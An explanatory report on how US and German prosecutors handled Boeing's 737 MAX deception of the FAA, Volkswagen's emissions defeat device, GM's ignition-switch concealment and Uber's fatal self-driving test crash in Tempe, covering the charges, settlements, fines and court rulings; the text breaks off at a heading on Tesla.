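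## Boeing 737 MAX: a fraud charge ended by agreement

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months of each other in 2018 and 2019, killing all 346 people on board. US prosecutors charged Boeing with deceiving the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, about flight-control software. Boeing admitted the facts, but the case ended in November 2025 without a trial or a conviction.

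### What Boeing hid from the FAA

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, to save fuel. Because of their size and position, the plane's nose tended to pitch up in a sharp turn at high speed. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose back down by adjusting the horizontal tail.

One group at the FAA decided whether the new plane was airworthy. Another, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much extra training pilots of the older 737 would need. Boeing wanted "Level B" training, which a pilot can complete in a few hours on a tablet. The more demanding "Level D" training requires a full-flight simulator, which costs an airline millions of dollars and takes pilots away from commercial flights.

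The U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) describes the deception, and Boeing accepted that account as true. In 2015 Boeing told the training group that MCAS could activate only in the high-speed turn, at roughly 60% to 80% of the speed of sound. It later extended the range down to 20%, which includes the speeds around takeoff and landing, but told only the airworthiness staff. Mark Forkner, the MAX's chief technical pilot and the agreement's "Boeing Employee-1", discovered the change in a simulator in November 2016 and wrote to a colleague, "So I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)".

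Neither pilot corrected the training group. Instead, Forkner asked the group to delete MCAS from its report, saying that the software worked only outside normal flying. The report that the FAA published in July 2017 specified Level B training and did not mention MCAS, and neither did the airlines' manuals.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, which pushed the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to raise it. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash and did not let it fly again until November 2020.

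### Why the charge was fraud

On 7 January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States by dishonestly interfering with the training group's work. Under the federal attribution rule, two pilots' guilt was enough to make the company guilty.

A charge over the deaths would have been much harder to bring. The federal manslaughter statute applies only in places under special federal jurisdiction, and both planes belonged to foreign airlines and crashed abroad. Boeing had also told the FAA's airworthiness staff how widely MCAS could activate, and a jury would probably have hesitated to call the company criminally reckless for selling a plane the FAA had certified. For the fraud charge, by contrast, prosecutors had Forkner's messages, which showed that he knew the training group had the wrong information. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government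 Status Report and Proposed Plea Agreement* (2024) called the fraud count "the most serious readily provable offense".

The fine was low because prosecutors based it on Boeing's gain rather than the victims' loss. Federal law caps a fine of this kind at twice the offender's gain or twice the victims' loss, whichever is greater. Prosecutors put the gain at $243.6 million, the amount Boeing saved because the MAX did not require simulator training, so they could ask for at most $487.2 million. Lawyers for some of the families used the loss and asked for $24.8 billion.

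The deaths did affect the families' legal status. In October 2022, Judge Reed O'Connor in Fort Worth, Texas, ruled that the conspiracy had directly and proximately harmed the families, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's case timeline, *United States v. The Boeing Company*. As crime victims, they had a right to confer with prosecutors, which the department had denied them before the 2021 settlement. In February 2020, it had even told a representative of the families that Boeing was not under criminal investigation, according to *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), from the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas.

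### The 2021 agreement

Prosecutors filed the charge together with a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), Boeing owed about $2.51 billion: $1.77 billion to airlines for the grounding, $500 million to the victims' families, and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, less than 10% of the total. The penalty was the lowest figure in the sentencing range, although Boeing had frustrated the investigation for its first six months and had a criminal conviction from 1989.

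The prosecution cost Boeing less than the headline figure. Boeing could subtract what it had already paid the airlines from the $1.77 billion in airline compensation, and it announced that it had set aside that amount in earlier quarters. The new cost was $743.6 million.

The department did not require an outside monitor. It reasoned that the misconduct was neither pervasive nor "facilitated by senior management", and that other employees had told the airworthiness staff about the wider range of MCAS. It also gave Boeing credit for reforms, such as a new board safety committee and closer supervision of the technical pilots.

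### The Forkner trial and the absence of executives

Prosecutors indicted Forkner in October 2021. By the time his trial opened in March 2022, he faced four counts of wire fraud for allegedly cheating Boeing's US airline customers by hiding the change to MCAS. The jury acquitted him after less than two hours of deliberation. US prosecutors have charged no other individual over the crashes.

The verdict is in some tension with Boeing's signed admission that it was guilty through Forkner, but the charges were different, and a jury's doubts about an employee don't undo the company's admission. Forkner's main defence was that he was a scapegoat for the failures of Boeing's corporate culture. In the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, O'Connor wrote that the government's own case against the company was consistent with this defence.

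Fraud requires an intent to deceive, and the evidence of intent came from two technical pilots, but managers had set the goal the pilots were working towards. Forkner, one of the pilots, wrote in 2016 that a programme directive was "to not create any differences" from the older plane. In 2014 he had worried that if Boeing lost Level B, the blame would be "thrown squarely on my shoulders". This is close to the pressure for results that Coffee describes. The responsible corporate officer doctrine can make managers criminally liable for offences they did not know about, but it does not cover aviation.

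In September 2022 one executive, Dennis Muilenburg, paid $1 million to settle civil SEC charges of misleading investors about the MAX's safety, and Boeing paid $200 million. Muilenburg, who was chief executive at the time of both crashes, had left the company with stock and pension benefits worth about $62 million. Shareholders also sued Boeing's directors for neglecting safety, and the directors' insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement.

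### The door plug and the rejected plea deal

On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. In May the Justice Department said that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to build an adequate programme against fraud.

In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty. It would pay the maximum fine of $487.2 million, less the $243.6 million it had already paid, and serve three years' probation with an outside monitor. It would also spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety. The judge would decide how much restitution Boeing owed the families.

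O'Connor rejected the deal that December (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, *Order*, 2024). The department had promised to choose the monitor "in keeping with the Department's commitment to diversity and inclusion", which O'Connor took to mean it would consider race. He also objected that the deal sidelined the court, because the government would choose and supervise the monitor and Boeing could ignore the monitor's advice without violating its probation. He thought the government's attempt to make Boeing comply had failed after three years. Law professors quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Judge Didn't Need to Cite DEI to Reject Boeing Deal, Experts Say* thought the court's limited role would have been enough to justify the rejection, and one called the diversity issue "a bit of a red herring".

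Many of the families had opposed the plea deal as too weak, but the settlement that replaced it was weaker. O'Connor set a trial for June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, but Boeing and the Justice Department settled in May.

### The 2025 non-prosecution agreement

The new agreement required no guilty plea, probation or monitor. Boeing owed the remaining $243.6 million of the fine and another $444.5 million to the families. It still had to spend $455 million on compliance and safety, though money spent since July 2024 counted towards that total. Boeing would choose and hire its own compliance consultant.

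The department told O'Connor that the deal secured the maximum fine, more compensation and better compliance, and avoided an uncertain trial. It pointed to Forkner's acquittal and to the possibility that Boeing would contest the finding of breach, which Boeing (2024) had argued in a court filing that it could do. The department also said that Boeing had made "meaningful progress" against fraud. Air Data News noted that a conviction could have endangered Boeing's contracts with the Defense Department and NASA, but O'Connor did not mention this risk when summarizing the government's reasons.

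Some families supported the deal, but others objected that it let Boeing buy its way out of a conviction, set too low a fine and provided no independent oversight of the company. They also feared that it would be too late to refile the charge if Boeing broke its promises.

O'Connor agreed with much of this. He called the government's claim of litigation risk "unserious", because Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession to every element of the charge. Boeing had also agreed that the government alone would decide whether it had breached the agreement. He concluded that the deal failed to secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe. He is persuasive on the litigation risk, though by the department's calculation a trial could not have produced a larger fine. The settlement spared Boeing the conviction, the probation and the monitor.

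O'Connor nevertheless dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025, because he believed the law left him no choice.

### Whether a court may refuse an agreement

A federal judge's power over a settlement depends on its form. O'Connor could reject the plea deal because he thought it was against the public interest, and could have done so merely because it was too lenient. He had no authority to revise the terms of the 2021 deferred prosecution agreement. Prosecutors who want to drop a charge they have filed need the judge's permission ("leave of court"), but under Fifth Circuit precedent the judge must presume they are acting in good faith. The judge may refuse if, for example, the prosecutor took a bribe or wanted to harass the defendant, but not because the judge disagrees with the prosecutor about the public interest.

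Even if O'Connor had refused to dismiss the charge, it might have made little difference, because prosecutors had committed in the 2025 agreement not to pursue Boeing in that case. The objecting families called this an "unprecedented effort to short-circuit" judicial review. Some of them asked O'Connor to appoint a special prosecutor, but he refused.

The families appealed, and three Fifth Circuit judges ruled against them on 31 March 2026. The judges held that Boeing's breach had ended the 2021 agreement, which made the challenge to it moot. They found that prosecutors had properly consulted the families in 2025 and that the department could still refile the charge if Boeing broke the new agreement. They also held that the victims' rights law gave them no jurisdiction to review the dismissal itself. They left open whether a court may ever set aside a prosecution agreement because prosecutors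 violated victims' rights.

In April the families asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling created a "mootness" loophole for corporate defendants (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*). The court refused in May (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). The families do not appear to have petitioned the Supreme Court, and the deadline has passed. The defence lawyer Sack sees the growing influence of victims as a feature of the case (2025, *Boeing DPA Drama Comes To A Close*). That influence got the families a hearing, but not the trial many of them wanted.

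### What the case cost Boeing

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Criminal penalties, 2021 and 2025 combined | $487.2 million |
| Compensation to families under the two agreements | $944.5 million |
| Compensation to airlines under the 2021 agreement | $1.77 billion |
| Boeing's January 2020 estimate of the cost of the grounding | More than $18 billion |
| Boeing's revenue in 2018, the last full year before the grounding | $101 billion |

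The criminal penalties came to less than two days of Boeing's 2018 revenue, and to less than 3% of the estimated cost of the grounding. (That estimate includes compensation to airlines, so the two figures overlap.)

The 2021 penalty equaled what Boeing had saved on training. In the expected-penalty model, a fine of that size removes the gain only if the company is certain to pay it. Even the doubled fine deters only if the chance of paying it is above 50%. The grounding was a far greater threat, with a loss of $18 billion. At that price, hiding the change to MCAS to save $243.6 million would lose money on average if it raised the chance of a grounding by more than about 1.4 percentage points. The two pilots probably never made that calculation, since Forkner's messages show him worrying about Level B and not about a crash.

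Under the two agreements, families receive an average of about $2.7 million per victim and can still sue. In August 2026 a federal jury in Illinois awarded $29 million to the family of one passenger, a United Nations engineer, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. Investors have had less success. Reuters' *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout* (2026) reports that shareholders who accused Boeing of overstating its commitment to safety lost their class action status in July.

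### Boeing's conduct after 2021

Boeing changed how it dealt with regulators much more than how it ran its factories. It appointed its first global chief compliance officer in 2020, and during the agreement it introduced rules and training on what staff tell the FAA. But prosecutors found that Boeing had received numerous reports of workers breaking its rules on recording the removal of parts, and hundreds of reports about staff improperly signing off work. Out-of-sequence work makes defects more likely, but senior executives had prioritized moving planes through the factory over reducing it.

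The door plug failed for much the same reason. Federal accident investigators found that workers had removed the plug to repair rivets, that Boeing had no record of the removal, and that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing.

The 2021 agreement was poorly suited to preventing this because its required reforms, like the charge, were about fraud. Prosecutors could address problems on the assembly line only by treating bad factory records as a source of false statements to the FAA. A civil settlement aimed directly at the factories, the FAA's *Boeing Settlement Agreement* (2021), did not prevent the failure either. In it, Boeing had promised to revise its procedures to reduce the risk of presenting planes with known or suspected defects for certification.

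The FAA acted more forcefully after the door plug blew out. It capped MAX production at 38 planes a month and did not raise the limit until October 2025. In the 2025 agreement, prosecutors credited Boeing with improvements made under the FAA's closer oversight since January 2024. The threat of prosecution may also have helped, since the finding of breach came in the same period, but the evidence doesn't show how much each contributed. The FAA's fines probably made little difference. It proposed $3.1 million for hundreds of safety violations around that time, including some connected with the door plug.

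Boeing's obligations under the 2025 agreement last until at least May 2027, unless the Justice Department ends them early. The department alone decides whether Boeing has met them.

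## Volkswagen and General Motors: prosecuted for deception

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that cheated on emissions tests. General Motors (GM) sold small cars with an ignition switch that could cut the engine and disable the airbags. US prosecutors charged both companies with deceiving regulators and customers, not with selling the cars. They later took the same approach with Boeing. Volkswagen pleaded guilty, and two of its employees went to prison in the United States. GM avoided a conviction and none of its employees faced charges, although its compensation fund linked the switch to 124 deaths.

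### How Volkswagen's software recognised a test

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs and help form smog. In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine to meet stricter US limits on these gases. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the engineers realised they could not design one that met the limits and attracted enough American buyers, and decided to cheat on the tests.

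Regulators test a car on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The car follows a published drive cycle, a fixed pattern of speeds that engineers know in advance. Volkswagen's software, a type known as a defeat device, checked whether the car was following one of these cycles. If it was, the emissions controls worked well enough for the car to pass. Otherwise, the software cut the controls back, and the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

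Around 2012 parts in some of the cars began to fail, and engineers suspected that running in test mode was straining the exhaust system. They explained the software to two managers, who, according to the US indictment, encouraged them to keep hiding it. In 2014 engineers reprogrammed the cars to start in road mode and switch to test mode only when the software detected a test. They also made the software check the angle of the steering wheel, because a car being tested on rollers does not need to be steered. Volkswagen installed the changes in customers' cars and told regulators that the update was meant to fix durability and emissions problems.

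Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road with portable equipment, and published their results in March 2014. For the next 18 months, California's air regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked Volkswagen increasingly detailed questions, and the company's staff blamed innocent technical faults. The EPA announced the violation on 18 September 2015.

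### The guilty plea and the civil settlements

Volkswagen pleaded guilty in Detroit in March 2017 to three felonies. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty* lists them as conspiracy to defraud the United States, commit wire fraud and violate the Clean Air Act; obstruction of justice, for destroying documents; and importing goods by means of false statements, for telling customs officials that the cars met emissions limits. Volkswagen also accepted three years' probation and an independent monitor.

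| What Volkswagen agreed to pay in the United States | Amount |
|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $2.8 billion |
| Civil penalties for clean-air and customs violations | $1.45 billion |
| Civil penalty over loans and leases for the cars | $50 million |
| Civil settlement for cars with 2.0-litre engines | $14.7 billion |
| Civil settlement for cars with 3.0-litre engines | $1 billion |

These sums come to $20 billion for about 590,000 cars, or roughly $34,000 a car, and the criminal fine was 14% of the total. The largest settlement set aside about $10 billion to buy back cars and compensate their owners. Volkswagen also settled with its dealers, according to DW's *Volkswagen admits guilt in US criminal charges* (2017). Most of the money was therefore paid under civil law, which fits Khanna's argument that civil law can serve the purposes of corporate criminal liability. The prospect of a criminal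 case may have made Volkswagen more willing to settle, but we can't tell that from the size of the settlements.

### What the Clean Air Act makes a crime

Selling a car with a defeat device violates the Clean Air Act but is not a crime under it. The act's vehicle provisions forbid carmakers to sell new cars without a valid EPA certificate and forbid anyone to fit a defeat device, but the penalties for both are civil. In 2015 a manufacturer faced a penalty of up to $37,500 per car, or about $22 billion for 590,000 cars. The act's criminal penalties for exceeding emissions limits apply to factories, power stations and other fixed sources.

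However, the act makes it a crime for anyone, including carmakers, to knowingly make a false statement in a document that the act requires. The maximum sentence for a first offence is two years in prison. Carmakers must apply for new certificates every model year, and Volkswagen hid the software from the EPA each time. Prosecutors charged individual employees with this false-statement offence, as well as conspiracy and wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years. They left the sale of the polluting cars to the EPA's civil case.

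### Prison terms in the United States and trials in Germany

James Liang, an engineer who helped develop the software, pleaded guilty in 2016 and cooperated with prosecutors. In August 2017 a federal judge in Detroit sentenced him to 40 months in prison and a $200,000 fine.

A grand jury indicted six more executives and employees in January 2017. Five were thought to be in Germany, which does not extradite its citizens to the United States. The sixth, Oliver Schmidt, had run Volkswagen's environmental office in Michigan and then worked on emissions issues for the brand's head of development. FBI agents arrested him in Miami while he was visiting the United States. Schmidt pleaded guilty to conspiracy and to violating the Clean Air Act, and in December 2017 he was sentenced to seven years in prison and fined $400,000. In 2018, US prosecutors also charged Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's chief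 executive until the scandal broke, but he has remained in Germany.

German law does not hold companies criminally liable, so the €1 billion fine that Volkswagen accepted in 2018 was administrative. Only €5 million of it was punishment, and the rest took back the company's gains. In May 2025, after a trial of almost four years, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers of fraud. The former head of diesel development received four and a half years in prison, another manager two years and seven months, and the other two suspended sentences. According to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *VW-Abgasaffäre*, all four consider themselves scapegoats and have appealed, so the convictions are not final.

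Winterkorn was originally a defendant in the same trial. The court separated his case because of his health and has since provisionally discontinued it because he is unfit to stand trial. He has denied any criminal responsibility.

The fifth and last large trial in Braunschweig opened on 24 November 2026. Prosecutors accuse six former managers and employees of knowing about the illegal software and failing to stop Volkswagen from making and marketing the cars. This accusation comes close to punishing people for putting an unlawful product on the market, though the charge is still fraud. The Ostfriesen-Zeitung reports that the court has scheduled hearings until December 2028, more than 13 years after the scandal broke. In another of the trials, prosecutors originally accused eleven people, but eight paid to have their cases dropped. Punishment this slow and uncertain probably deters much less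 than the length of the sentences suggests.

### General Motors' ignition switch

GM's switch needed too little force to turn. A driver's knee could knock the key chain and move the key from "Run" to "Accessory", shutting off the engine, the power steering and the airbags.

GM's engineers knew before production began in 2002 that a prototype of the ignition switch had failed the company's own specification, but the engineer in charge approved the switch anyway. When drivers reported sudden stalls in 2004 and 2005, GM decided that the switch was not a safety problem. It sent dealers advice on avoiding stalls and told the public that the cars were safe. According to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York), GM also rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car and made stalls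 much rarer.

GM eventually recalled more than two million cars, so the better key would have cost a few million dollars at most. Even a modest expected penalty would have justified that expense if GM had recognised the danger, but its engineers did not understand that turning the key also disabled the airbags. *(Still) "Unsafe at Any Speed"* (Steinzor, 2015) describes how a Wisconsin state trooper made the connection in 2007 while investigating a fatal crash. Some GM employees had the trooper's report in their files, but the committees studying the switch overlooked it.

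By the spring of 2012, GM staff investigating crashes had made the connection themselves, and some supervisors and lawyers knew about it. Federal rules gave GM five days to report a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the vehicle-safety regulator, but GM took about 20 months. During that time, staff kept the investigation outside the normal recall process, and GM dealers sold used cars with certificates stating that the ignition systems met safety standards. GM also gave NHTSA misleading assurances at least twice about how promptly it dealt with defects. The recall began in February 2014, after lawyers for the family of a young woman killed in a crash had found that GM had redesigned the switch years earlier.

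The number of deaths is disputed. GM had acknowledged 15 by September 2015, and its compensation fund accepted 124 claims. AP's *GM Reaches Deal With Feds Over Ignition Switch Issue* put the deaths linked to the switch at 169 or more.

### The 2015 agreement with GM

On 17 September 2015, the day before the EPA announced Volkswagen's violation, prosecutors in New York charged GM with scheming to conceal facts from NHTSA and with wire fraud. They filed the charges with a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, in which GM admitted the facts, accepted an independent monitor and agreed to forfeit $900 million. The forfeiture was made in a parallel civil case and was not legally a criminal fine. The same day, GM announced that it would pay $575 million to settle most of the private lawsuits.

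The charges covered only GM's concealment from 2012 to 2014. Preet Bharara, the US attorney in Manhattan, said at least one person had died in a crash related to the switch during that time, NPR reported (Glinton, 2015). The criminal case did not cover deaths before 2012, although GM had by then known for years that the switch was substandard.

Toyota had paid $1.2 billion to the same prosecutors in 2014 for concealing defects that made cars accelerate unexpectedly. GM probably paid less because it cooperated. Prosecutors praised it for investigating itself quickly, handing over privileged documents, firing wrongdoers and compensating victims.

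Prosecutors never charged an individual at General Motors. Insurance Journal's *Why No GM Employees Have Been Prosecuted for Faulty Ignitions* (2015) reports US Attorney Preet Bharara's explanation that a carmaker's employees may legally put a potentially deadly product on the market, but may not hide the danger from the regulator. Carmakers usually divide the duty to report among so many employees that prosecutors cannot blame any one of them for a failure. Each may have had "only partial knowledge", he said, and a conviction generally requires proof of criminal intent.

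Emmet Sullivan, a federal judge ruling in an unrelated case, called the GM settlement "a shocking example of potentially culpable individuals not being criminally charged", Prison Legal News reported. A GM customer had already been convicted over a death that the switch caused. *The Next Top Prosecutor and White Collar Crime* (Steinzor, 2015) gives the example of Candice Anderson, whose Chevrolet stalled and hit a tree, killing her fiancé. Texas police charged her with reckless homicide, and she pleaded guilty and spent five years on probation. A judge cleared her record after GM admitted in 2014 that the car was to blame.

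### The gap in US vehicle-safety law

US vehicle-safety law requires carmakers to meet federal standards, report safety defects and recall dangerous cars. Carmakers that break these rules face civil penalties. It is not a specific federal offence for a carmaker to sell a car it knows to be dangerous.

The only criminal provision in vehicle-safety law, section 30170 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, punishes lying about or concealing information. Congress added it in 2000, after a scandal over Firestone tyres that came apart on the road. It carries up to 15 years in prison, compared with the usual five for lying to the federal government, but it is very narrow. Prosecutors must prove that someone lied or concealed a fact in connection with certain reporting duties, specifically intending to mislead the government about a defect that has already killed or seriously injured someone. A person who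 did not know that the violation would lead to an accident causing death or serious injury can escape punishment by correcting the report within a reasonable time. The Justice Department can't start grand jury proceedings unless the Secretary of Transportation asks it to. The main rule is unchanged in the April 2026 edition of the U.S. Code.

Bharara told reporters that no existing law was "specifically designed to impose criminal penalties" for a carmaker's failure to disclose defects. This was slightly too strong, since section 30170 punishes some concealment of defects. But section 30170 refers to the duties in section 30166, which covers records and reports, while the duty to notify NHTSA of a defect is in section 30118. It is therefore uncertain whether missing the five-day deadline alone could ever be a crime under section 30170. The duty to notify also begins only when a manufacturer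 learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it affects safety, which gives a company a reason to delay that decision.

The civil penalty was too small to counter this. NHTSA fined GM $35 million, the legal maximum at the time, while GM spent about $3 billion on recalls of all kinds in the first half of 2014. Even if NHTSA were certain to discover a concealed defect, such a fine would give a carmaker little reason to start an expensive recall. The eCFR's *Civil penalties for violations of specified provisions of Title 49* gives the current maximum for a related series of violations as about $139 million, still less than 5% of what GM spent on recalls in those six months. Lawsuits and lost sales give carmakers a stronger reason to recall, but only if the defect becomes known.

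Steinzor argues that states could also charge executives with reckless homicide under state law. Indiana brought that charge against Ford itself after three teenagers burned to death in a Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank was vulnerable in rear-end collisions. A jury acquitted the company in 1980. The maximum fine would have been $30,000. States have rarely brought similar cases since.

Food law is stricter because some offences, such as the one in Park's case, require no proof of knowledge. Two brothers whose cantaloupes were linked to 33 deaths pleaded guilty to such offences and received probation. Four days after the GM agreement, a judge sentenced the head of a peanut company to 28 years in prison over a salmonella outbreak linked to nine deaths. Prosecutors had evidence that the company knowingly shipped contaminated food and faked its safety certificates, so the longer sentence reflects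 proof of intent as well as stricter law. Still, a vehicle-safety law modelled on food law would have let prosecutors charge GM's managers without proving who knew what.

After the GM case, Robert Weissman, the president of Public Citizen, asked Congress to make it a crime for corporate officers to knowingly conceal serious dangers that lead to deaths. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, replied that criminal statutes can't protect people from every hidden danger, which is true but hardly a reason to leave deliberate concealment unpunished. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Edward Markey also tried to change the law, but failed. Weissman's proposal would have created a broader offence of concealing information, but a company that openly sold a dangerous car would still have committed no crime.

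### Why only Volkswagen's employees went to prison

Volkswagen's software was itself evidence of intent. It was designed to make a car behave differently during a test, so its designers could not plausibly claim it was an engineering mistake. GM's switch was a bad part that engineers had misjudged, and for years the failure to recall it looked more like incompetence than deceit.

Prosecutors could also identify who had decided to cheat at Volkswagen. The indictment describes a meeting at which the head of engine development authorised the project, knowing that the cars could pass US tests only with the software. At GM, the problem passed through committees that kept few minutes, and the company's internal investigators concluded that "No single person owned any decision." From 2012 GM asked three senior managers in turn to push for a solution, one of whom did not remember being asked.

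Bharara's explanation is convincing for the years before 2012, but less so afterwards. By his own office's account, some employees knew about a deadly defect, kept the inquiry out of the normal process and misled the regulator. In July 2013, GM's outside lawyers warned it in writing that a jury would almost certainly find the switch defective and unreasonably dangerous. Steinzor, writing before the agreement, thought the three managers and the company's own lawyers should be targets of a criminal investigation, because deliberately avoiding the truth can count as knowledge. She is less persuasive when she suggests that courts would judge their intent by what a reasonable person would have done, because that is a test for negligence and section 30170 requires a specific intention to mislead.

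Prosecutors could have charged GM employees with the same crimes as the company, wire fraud and concealing facts from the government, so the available offences mattered less than they might seem to. But while one guilty employee was enough for a case against the company, convicting a particular manager required proof of what that manager knew and intended. Prosecutors had no lesser offence to charge if they couldn't prove this.

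Timing may also have helped the Volkswagen investigators. A week before the GM agreement, the Justice Department issued guidelines meant to increase prosecutions of individuals. The guidelines applied mainly to new investigations. They had no apparent effect on the GM case, but the Volkswagen investigation began soon afterwards.

Prison sentences in the two cases reflected the evidence of deception rather than the number of deaths. Volkswagen employees went to prison, although nitrogen oxides shorten lives in a way that cannot be traced to particular cars. Nobody at GM went to prison, although its defect killed people whose families could name the car and the part that failed.

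### What changed afterwards

Volkswagen's civil settlement required it to test its cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed the cheating. Road tests make a defeat device much easier to detect, which raises the chance of a penalty. But the case did not end cheating by other manufacturers. Hino, the Toyota subsidiary given a $522 million criminal fine in 2025, admitted submitting false applications for engine approval until 2019, two years after Volkswagen's guilty plea.

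Carmakers recalled 64 million vehicles in the United States in 2014, more than in the previous three years combined. The GM scandal probably made them more cautious, though defective airbags from the supplier Takata also added to the total. The recalls happened before GM's criminal settlement, when the pressure came from Congress, NHTSA, lawsuits and a criminal investigation that had just begun.

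NHTSA's civil settlement required GM to report more about possible defects, change how it identified them and meet regularly with the regulator. GM completed its deferred prosecution agreement, and a judge dismissed the charges in 2018. Cruise, GM's automated-car subsidiary, later admitted giving NHTSA a false report about a crash.

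## Automated cars: Uber, Tesla and Cruise

Uber, Tesla and Cruise have all put partly or fully self-driving cars on public roads, and some have killed or badly injured people. Only Cruise appears to have faced a criminal charge over its automated driving, and that charge concerned a misleading accident report, much like the case against its parent company, GM. When prosecutors brought charges over deaths, they charged the person in the driver's seat. The state authorities that control permits acted much faster than prosecutors or civil courts, usually within weeks.

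### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

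The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It first classified her as a vehicle, then switched repeatedly between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", the label for unknown objects. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane.

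With 1.2 seconds left, the software predicted a collision that gentle steering or braking could not prevent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second in such an emergency, without braking or alerting the operator, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. After that second it was too late to avoid Herzberg, and Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The car sounded an alert, began to slow gradually and hit her at 39 mph. Volvo's emergency braking might have helped, but Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving.

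Uber relied on Vasquez to prevent a crash like this. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the drive, and she looked back at the road only about a second before impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

The National Transportation Safety Board listed Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor in the crash. The testing unit had more than 1,000 staff but no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. In autumn 2017 Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. It already knew that some operators didn't watch the road. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them breaking its ban on phones, and dismissed nine. Even so, managers seldom checked the videos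 from inside the cars, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019) quotes the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, who called the crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not put safety first.

Federal law bars the use of any part of an NTSB report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, so victims have to prove a company's failures with other evidence. Herzberg's family did not need to, because Uber settled with them soon after the crash, according to Fortune (2019).

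### The decision not to charge Uber

Yavapai County took the case because prosecutors in Maricopa County, where Tempe is located, had a potential conflict of interest (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). On 4 March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that her office did not explain its reasons. Polk did recommend that the police investigate Vasquez further.

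Arizona's attribution rule may have been one reason Uber was not charged. It is narrower than the federal rule because a company is generally guilty of a felony only if its directors or a senior manager took part in the offence, authorised it or recklessly tolerated it. Vasquez's negligence would therefore not automatically have counted as Uber's. Prosecutors would have needed evidence against senior people, and Uber could have answered that it trained its operators, banned phones and dismissed some of the people who broke the ban. Uber had also not broken any federal safety standard for automated driving.

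The case against Uber was still stronger than a one-sentence dismissal suggests. The company had chosen the one-second delay, disabled the Volvo's braking and removed the second operator while knowing that some operators used their phones. The NTSB published its full findings eight months after Polk's decision, but prosecutors did not reopen the case against Uber.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, a felony. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Transport Topics' *Backup Driver in Autonomous Uber Death Pleads Guilty*. The Phoenix television station ABC15 reported that the offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. The prosecution ended more than five years after the crash and punished only Vasquez, who had designed neither the software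 nor the staffing policy.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. A week later, Arizona's governor ordered the state to suspend Uber's permission to test there, and Uber closed its Tempe operation in May. It resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with a top speed of 25 mph and two people in each car. The software no longer delayed braking or discarded an object's earlier positions. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, a September 2018 version of the software began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. If Uber could fix the problem within six months of the crash, it could probably have fixed it beforehand.

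### Tesla's drivers and a federal inquiry

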